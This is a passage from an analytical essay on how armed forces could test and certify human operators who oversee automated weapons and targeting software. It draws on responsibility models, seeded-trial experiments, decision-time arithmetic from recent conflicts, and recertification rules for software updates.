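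Seeded trials also do not necessarily improve the performance they measure. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

### How much does the operator add?

An operator may make few errors simply because the computer makes few. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to estimate how much the person contributes beyond the machine. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

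H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. If X is the operator's choice to engage or not, and Y is the computer's label, the operator's share of responsibility is

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The operator's share of control is the uncertainty about the operator's choice that remains once the reviewer knows the computer's label, divided by the total uncertainty about that choice. Suppose the computer labels half of all tracks hostile, and the operator follows each label nine times in ten. The operator's choices have an entropy of one bit, of which 0.47 bits remain once the label is known, so the operator's share is 47 per cent. An operator who always follows the label has a share of zero.

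Douer and Meyer applied the model to a simplified autonomous weapon. They assumed a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the machine is, has independent information about each target, and faces no time pressure. If the machine's sensitivity was more than twice the operator's, the operator's share fell below 20 per cent. If it was three times the operator's, the share was close to zero unless the operator and the designers valued the outcomes very differently. Requiring the operator to approve each shot gave the same share as letting the operator veto it, because the model ignores time.

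They then tested the predictions in two experiments with 90 students. The students played factory inspectors who judged from a rectangle's length whether an item was defective, while a red or green square showed how an automated system had classified it.

| Student's ability | System's ability | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
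| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |
| Low | High (repeated in the second experiment) | 12% | 43% |
| Low | High, but far quicker to report defects | 73% | 85% |

Across these six conditions, the correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.98, but a high correlation doesn't mean the values matched. Students with low ability intervened far more than they should have when the system was good. Their combined sensitivity with the system was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have done better to follow it every time.

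A large human share is a poor goal for a review, because the formula gives 100 per cent to an operator who ignores the computer and tosses a coin. A small share can also mislead, because the formula weights decisions by how often they occur, not by what is at stake. An operator who follows the computer all year except to stop one shot at an airliner has done the job well but has a share close to zero.

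The model is more useful for assessing the job than the person doing it. In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer and Meyer (2019) applied it to a common fault in a dairy factory. The automation was so much better than the worker that the best possible worker would always have followed it, so the worker's share of responsibility was zero. They warn that employers may blame operators who were right to trust the machine. If the model gave the same result for a weapon, the operator's signature would be weak evidence of human control.

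### Simulators, seeded trials and logs

| Format | Does the reviewer know the truth? | Are errors as rare as in service? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced simulator test | Yes | Usually not | Operators are more alert than usual |
| Unannounced seeded trials | Yes | Yes, if examiners use few | Too few cases per person; danger on a live weapon |
| Operational logs | Often not | Yes | Missing answers and hindsight |

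Simulators are the only practical place to show one operator many errors, although operators can game them.

Unannounced seeded trials are better evidence of ordinary behaviour, but their results accumulate slowly. Each radiologist in the hospital experiment saw about eight test cases in nine months, roughly half of them with cancer. At that rate, showing one radiologist 59 cancers would take about 11 years. Seeded trials can therefore measure a crew's performance over a year, but rarely an individual's. Airports can run threat image projection every day because they screen a huge number of bags.

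The hospital could insert its test cases safely because the radiologists read the images in batches, hours or days after the examination. Evans and colleagues used fictitious names and kept the cases out of official reports. Anyone who tried to file an abnormal report learned at once that the case was a test. A missile battery has no such delay, and a false track on a live weapon can lead it to destroy a real aircraft, as happened with Patriot in 2003. An operator who knows that some tracks are fake may also dismiss a real missile as a test. Examiners should keep false targets off any console that can fire or that someone is using to defend the base. A separate console replaying recorded traffic is much safer, though probably less like an ordinary night.

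Test cases can surprise people who know about the programme. The radiologists had agreed in writing to take part, so they knew that test cases might appear but not when. Armed forces could likewise tell operators to expect test cases without saying when.

Logs are the only direct record of real operations, but often nobody knows what a logged object was. A reviewer can therefore report an operator's accuracy as a range. Suppose an operator overruled 20 labels in a year, and later evidence shows that eight of the labels were wrong, six were right and six remain unresolved. The operator was correct to overrule between 40 and 70 per cent of them. Counting only the 14 resolved cases would give 57 per cent, which could be badly wrong if some kinds of object are harder to identify afterwards.

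The responsibility formula has the advantage of needing only the label and the operator's choice, so a service could calculate an operator's share from logs without knowing what any track actually was. A share near zero for months might mean that the operator approves everything or that the computer is excellent, and seeding errors in a simulator could help to show which. Douer and Meyer (2023) warn in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* that the calculation assumes stable conditions, so reviewers should not combine data from before and after a software update.

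Another problem with logs is hindsight, because reviewers know how an action turned out. Douer and Meyer propose scoring a single past action by how reasonable it was given what the person knew at the time. The best available action scores 1, and a much worse one scores close to 0. This is the right principle, but the score depends on the values an analyst assigns to outcomes such as losing a base or an airliner. Doubling every value would leave the preferences unchanged but lower a score of 0.6 to 0.36.

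As a simpler protection, reviewers could watch a recording of the operator's screen up to the moment of decision and judge the decision before learning what happened. If investigators mix the recording of an accident with recordings of uneventful operations, reviewers cannot assume that every case ended badly.

Secrecy is a harder problem. A list of the false labels that crews accept would be very valuable to an enemy, so a service has good reason to classify it. A less respectable reason is that the list might embarrass the weapon's buyers. The service could show the details to an outside inspector and publish only how many operators took the test and how many passed.

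### A sketch of a workable review

The following review for the air-base battery is a construction from these parts, not an existing scheme, and its numbers are illustrative.

The review starts with a 40-minute simulator session of 120 tracks, 30 of them with wrong labels. The errors include aircraft labelled as missiles, missiles labelled as aircraft, and mislabelling caused by a silent fault in the identification equipment. An operator who misses five or more of the 30 has to retrain and pass a new set before running the battery in automatic mode. This rule would fail about 97 per cent of operators who miss 30 per cent of such errors, and would wrongly fail fewer than 2 per cent of those who miss 5 per cent. It would pass about a quarter of those who miss 20 per cent. The commander sets a separate limit for rejecting correct labels, and examiners ask operators for their reasons after the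 session.

Each operator also completes an unannounced three-hour session on a disconnected console, watching recorded traffic in which three labels are wrong. If the battery has 12 operators, two rounds produce 72 seeded errors, enough for a useful estimate of how the crew performs when errors are rare. Each operator sees only six of these errors, too few to judge an individual, so nobody loses a certificate because of the results. If the crew misses a much larger share of errors than in the short session, the commander should look at shift length, workload and the display before sending anyone for retraining.

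Every month, software calculates each operator's response times and share of responsibility from the logs. Reviewers from another unit, who are not shown the outcomes, then watch every case in which the operator overruled a label and ten random cases in which the operator accepted one. The random cases are essential because an operator who accepts every label would otherwise escape this review.

Session timing depends on how fast the relevant skills fade and how often the software changes. If a service could run only one part, the 40-minute session would probably be the best choice, because only it presents each operator with enough known errors to identify those who should not be at the console.

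## Can review help when decisions take seconds?

On February 28, 2026, the United States began an air campaign against Iran. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) repeats the figure. One person approving every target over those 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each.

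Each target gets more time if several teams work at once. Ten teams would have had about 14 minutes per target, and 50 teams 72 minutes. A commander can also calculate the staff needed from the time a proper check takes. If each target needs 30 minutes of one person's attention, 1,000 targets need 500 hours of work, or about 21 people checking at every moment of the day.

Much of the checking may also have happened earlier. The U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that the strikes followed months and in some cases years of planning against these targets. Hürriyet Daily News' *US targets numerous Iranian military assets in first day of operation* reports an Israeli official's claim that the two countries spent thousands of hours on a joint target list. The first day's total therefore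 does not show how long or how well anyone reviewed a target.

The pace later fell to about one target every four minutes, based on the count of more than 11,000 targets in 29 days in U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). Comparisons with earlier wars are imprecise. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) quotes Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, saying the assault was nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

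Maven is software that gathers intelligence, marks possible targets and suggests which weapons to use. A person orders each strike, so Maven's users have a different job from the operator of the air-base battery. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven with about 20 people matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If each person worked a 12-hour shift and each cell faced 1,000 targets a day, the large cell would have 24 hours of staff time per target and the small one about 14 minutes.

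Software now does much of the work that once filled those 24 hours. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said people used to spend 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. Three per cent of 24 hours is 43 minutes, so even if the software did all the assembling, the small cell would have only about a third of that for analysis. This calculation is rough, but it is a reason to want evidence for CSIS's claim that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. The Pentagon and Palantir, which builds the software, declined to comment on its performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). DefenseScoop reports that Cooper said humans will always make the final decisions, but he did not say how long those decisions take.

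### Approval times in Gaza

The most specific public claim about approval times concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used to mark suspected militants in Gaza. The Washington Times (2024) reports that in April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the person was male (reproduced in Longreads, 2024). Lavender's list reportedly held up to 37,000 people at one point, and the officers said the army knew the system was only 90 per cent accurate. Fortune (2024) could not verify these accounts.

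The Israeli army (IDF) replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists and that the "system" is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each one. It did not say how long these steps take. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) suggests that the army was describing how the process should work, while the officers were describing how people used it. That is plausible, but RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems.

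Elliott also used the army's own announcement that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He guessed that about ten military lawyers were on duty at a time, which would give each lawyer 17 minutes per target. He thought careful review at that pace was implausible. A former American military lawyer replied below the article that not every target needs a lawyer's review. If so, the number of lawyers is a poor measure of how carefully the army checked its targets.

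More time would have done little to help the officer who described the 20-second check if it had gone to the same question, because confirming that a person is male doesn't show whether he is the right man. If one in ten names on a list of 37,000 were wrong, 3,700 people would be wrongly listed. A review of these analysts could have included files on wrongly listed men to see whether anyone rejected them.

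### Workload in Ukraine

Ukraine's Avengers software identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras, according to The Cipher Brief, and people still validate the targets. That maximum averages one every 50 seconds, day and night, but it does not show how busy each analyst is. A hundred analysts sharing the work would each have only 120 a week.

Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* reports that Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, up from about 10,000 in 2024. Most of these need a pilot, and Ukraine is trying to change that. Ukrainian companies are developing interceptor swarms that one operator would control, according to RBC-Ukraine's *One operator, multiple drones* (2026). Ukraine's Octopus interceptor already attacks incoming drones without a person approving each interception.

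### Experiments on haste and overload

Most experiments on time pressure use simple tasks and volunteers. In face matching, people decide whether two photographs show the same person. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people relied more on automation when they had less time. It also cites an earlier study in which people were right about 60 per cent of the time when they saw the faces for 0.2 seconds, and nearly 90 per cent of the time with two seconds or no limit. In another study, both novices and professional facial examiners did worse with two seconds than with 30. Haste evidently makes experts less accurate too, though it may affect them less.

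Time pressure does not always make people depend more on a machine. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, volunteers using an aid that was right 85 per cent of the time depended on it no more when they were rushed. This was sensible, because they were more accurate without it. Earlier studies with stricter time limits and highly reliable aids had found that the aid could offset some of the effect of time pressure on performance. The battery's operator also has very little time and a very reliable machine, and relying on it will usually be correct. The danger is that the operator will also rely on it in the rare cases when its label is wrong.

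One known remedy for over-reliance on a machine is to have people answer before they see its advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) notes that this also slows people down. It therefore suits an analyst with ten minutes much better than an operator with ten seconds.

People report a higher workload when several problems coincide. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), online volunteers watched several small drones and rated their workload. The median ratings were 66 and 72.5 in the easier scenarios, and 84.5 and 86 when several events coincided and at least one drone failed to respond correctly. The experiment does not separate the effect of the extra events from that of the failure, and people who feel overloaded may still decide well.

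The closest evidence on supervising a swarm comes from field trials by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. One person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed a threshold for overload, according to *GURU* (2026), which cites the trials. ASSURE (2021), a research alliance that studies drone safety, describes a US civil aviation rule against one person operating several drones at once.

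None of these experiments tests whether recently trained or recently assessed crews perform better under time pressure. The West Point cadets who followed wrong AI advice less often than the public had only seconds to answer, but the researchers did not vary the cadets' training. A service could test this fairly cheaply by assessing a random half of its crews, with feedback, and a month later giving all of them unfamiliar tracks with time limits of 30, ten and three seconds per track. If the assessed crews did better at 30 seconds but not at three, review would be improving only the slower decisions.

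### Is there a minimum time for a veto?

Some critics of autonomous weapons hold that below a certain decision time, no training can give an operator a real veto. Arithmetic supports them in extreme cases. Suppose the battery detects a cruise missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 250 metres per second, and must fire before it comes within eight kilometres. The operator has 48 seconds to decide. If ten such missiles arrive together, the operator has less than five seconds for each. If a single missile flies four times as fast, the operator has 12 seconds.

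The face-matching results suggest that people become less accurate when they have less time, but they don't show how much time other tasks need. Reading a radar track could take much longer than comparing two faces. A service could find the minimum for its own console by giving its best operators less and less time per track until they reject wrong labels no more often than right ones. If a likely raid would leave less time than that, the crew's certificate would not be evidence that the crew can veto individual shots.

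The operator may still have other kinds of control, such as stopping the whole weapon, which takes one decision however many tracks are on the screen. On Gettysburg, nearly five minutes passed between the radio plea to stop shooting and the order to cease fire. Crews can rehearse giving that order, and examiners can time how long they take.

Software can also pick out the doubtful tracks. If only two of the ten missile tracks look uncertain, the operator has 24 seconds for each. This works only if the software assigns low confidence to the labels it is likely to get wrong, because a wrong label with high confidence would never reach the operator. Examiners should therefore include some of these high-confidence errors in the test and treat a miss as evidence about the filter as well as the operator.

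### Reviewing commanders and planners

If people can't control each shot, they may still have control through earlier choices about the area, duration, target types and firing status. Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, an American conservative think tank, makes a version of this argument in Blaze Media (2026). He wants commanders to govern autonomous weapons with the orders that air defenders already use. He would allow "weapons free" only where targets are easy to tell from civilians, such as in a declared conflict zone at sea. In a crowded city, he would require "weapons hold", with a person authorising each engagement.

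Burak Oktenli makes a similar case in *The Hour That Worked*, a guest commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, using the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as his example. Bombers dropped 14 heavy bombs in about 25 minutes, but planners had spent several years choosing and testing the weapons for those targets. He wants people to exercise judgment before an operation, when they have time and full information.

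For some weapons, people make all their decisions before launch. Homeland Security News Wire reports a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that ten drones identified and attacked Russian soldiers on their own while cut off from their communications link. If the claim is accurate, the drones had no operator after launch whose reactions could be tested, and the only human decisions were whether and where to launch them.

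But a decision made early can still be wrong. On the first day of the 2026 campaign, an American missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. According to Oktenli, preliminary findings indicate that the targeting data were about nine years old, from when the building belonged to a military compound. He blames a targeting cycle that was too fast to leave time for checking the data. But Caine described months or years of planning. If the building was already on the prepared list, planners had plenty of time and still missed the change. Oktenli proposes a fixed point at which someone must confirm that the data are current, which makes sense in either case.

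Thibeau's scheme has a similar weakness because it depends on the commander judging the surroundings correctly. In 1988, the Vincennes was fighting gunboats at sea, but it was also close to an airliner's route.

These are good reasons to extend review to commanders and planners. In one respect commanders are easier to assess than operators, because examiners can test a commander's choices in many simulated raids. A commander might set the area, hours, target types and firing status for the air base, and the software could then simulate 500 nights and count the airliners hit and the incoming missiles missed. Halfway through, the examiner could reopen a civilian air route and see whether the commander changes the settings. The counts would depend on how realistic the simulated traffic and enemy were, so they would be better for comparing two sets of orders than for predicting losses. The examiner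 should also ask whether the commander has assigned enough people for the expected number of decisions.

For planners, the equivalent of a false label is a target file with out-of-date evidence. Suppose ten of 1,000 files are out of date. A reviewer who rechecks 100 at random has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. Finding one would warn the commander that the list has problems but leave most of the out-of-date files in place. Rechecking every file whose newest image is more than a few months old would probably prevent more mistakes.

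Assessing commanders cannot replace assessing operators. Under "weapons hold", a person still authorises each engagement, often quickly. Even a careful commander's settings can allow an attack on an airliner that the computer has mislabelled as a missile.

### Does rehearsal make fast decisions good?

With enough rehearsal, people may be able to decide well in seconds. In the Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* (2026), nine Ukrainian drone pilots said that hard work, tactics and teamwork mattered more than reflexes. However, they were successful pilots at a competition, and pilots who had practised just as hard but failed were less likely to be there.

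Rehearsal suits the physical part of the job. Bower and Martire (2026), in *Interceptor Training and Employment*, describe a Ukrainian course that the two American soldiers took on the P1-SUN, a small drone that chases other drones. Students practiced changing cameras, power settings and arming switches in the right order while flying, until they could do it without thinking. Each day, every student flew twice and navigated twice.

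Judgment is harder to rehearse than set procedures. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all placed the enemy in the same location, and he authorised them to shoot. They fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. This single case involved exhaustion as well as haste, and no autonomous weapon, but it shows that an elite, well-drilled team can agree on the wrong answer. The Patriot crews of 2003 had also rehearsed extensively, but mostly set procedures.

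What people rehearse therefore matters. The students who had met missed alarms in training were much better at catching the next one, though they did not have to decide within seconds. An operator with five seconds cannot weigh all the evidence but could learn to make one check every time, such as whether an object labelled "missile" is climbing. An examiner can test that habit at full speed, using tracks on which the check gives the right answer and a few on which it gives the wrong one.

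### Crews that change too quickly to re-test

Periodic review depends on the same people still being there for the next test. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week. Even much lower losses can make periodic review unworkable. A retest after six months would reach 53 per cent of the original operators in a unit that loses 10 per cent of them each month, and only 12 per cent in a unit that loses 30 per cent a month.

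Such a unit should put most of its effort into the first certification, and the P1-SUN course suggests that a country at war can keep certification strict. Students had two attempts at an obstacle course, without a warm-up, and nearly half of a class of about 30 to 40 failed. Those who passed trained for four days and then needed 40 out of 50 on a written exam. On the fifth day, an instructor who had not taught them graded a live flight. Some students failed the exam or the flight, and the rest received a numbered certificate for the P1-SUN, approved by a Ukrainian government official.

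The flight test Bower and Martire describe covered assembly, flying, navigation and arming. It did not include refusing to attack a friendly aircraft, although they call identifying friendly forces a difficult challenge when units' areas overlap. A short simulator session could add this. Ten wrong labels would be enough to reveal seriously unreliable operators, and a unit could run the session whenever a replacement arrived. If even that is impossible, the commander can restrict the newcomer in the same way as a crew whose certificate is overdue.

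### Recertification after a change in the system

Some weapons change much faster than armed forces usually re-test their crews. In RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, Richard Drake cites an estimate that drones need new software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks to stay effective, and notes that each update creates a need for training. At that rate, a crew certified on the US Air Force's 17-month cycle would go through six to 12 updates between tests.

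A single new function can change a pilot's job considerably, as the P1-SUN shows. DroneXL (2026) describes a demonstration in which the interceptor's AI detected a decoy long before the pilot could have, marked it with a green square, and flew towards it once the pilot let go of the controls. The course mainly tested whether students could fly. A pilot using the new function also has to judge whether the green square is on the right aircraft, and a certificate in manual flying is poor evidence of that skill. Bower and Martire warn that such aids cannot replace basic skills, so recertification should keep the flying test and add a test of this judgement.

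Full recertification after every update would be wasteful, since many updates change nothing that an operator sees or decides. One workable rule would match the check to the change:

| Change | Check before the crew uses automatic mode |
|---|---|
| Repair that leaves labels, controls and procedures as they were | Written notice |
| New controls, modes or firing procedure | Short drill at the console |
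| Different labels for some objects | Simulator session built around those objects |
| New task, such as supervising a weapon the operator used to steer | Full recertification |

Engineers could run the old and new software on the same recorded traffic to find out whether labels have changed. If the versions disagree on 40 of 10,000 tracks, the simulator session could use those 40. If they agree on all 10,000, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about three in 10,000, assuming that future traffic resembles the recordings. That assumption can fail when an enemy changes tactics, so agreement on old recordings is weaker evidence in wartime.

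The service could train part of the crew on a separate console and install the update once enough operators have passed. But an update that counters a new enemy weapon may be needed sooner. The commander could then install it at once and, until the crew has trained on it, allow automatic mode only where a mistake is least likely to kill civilians.

Weapons that keep learning in service are harder to fit into this scheme, because they change without a release date. The simplest solution is to switch off learning in the field and issue updates as numbered versions, each with its own check. If a force needs the weapon to adapt between versions, engineers could regularly use a fixed set of recordings to compare its labels with those of the version on which the crew was certified. If the differences exceeded a set limit, the crew would lose automatic mode until it had trained on them. The limit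 would have to be stricter for some differences, since one airliner newly labelled as a missile matters more than a hundred drones moved from one drone category to another.
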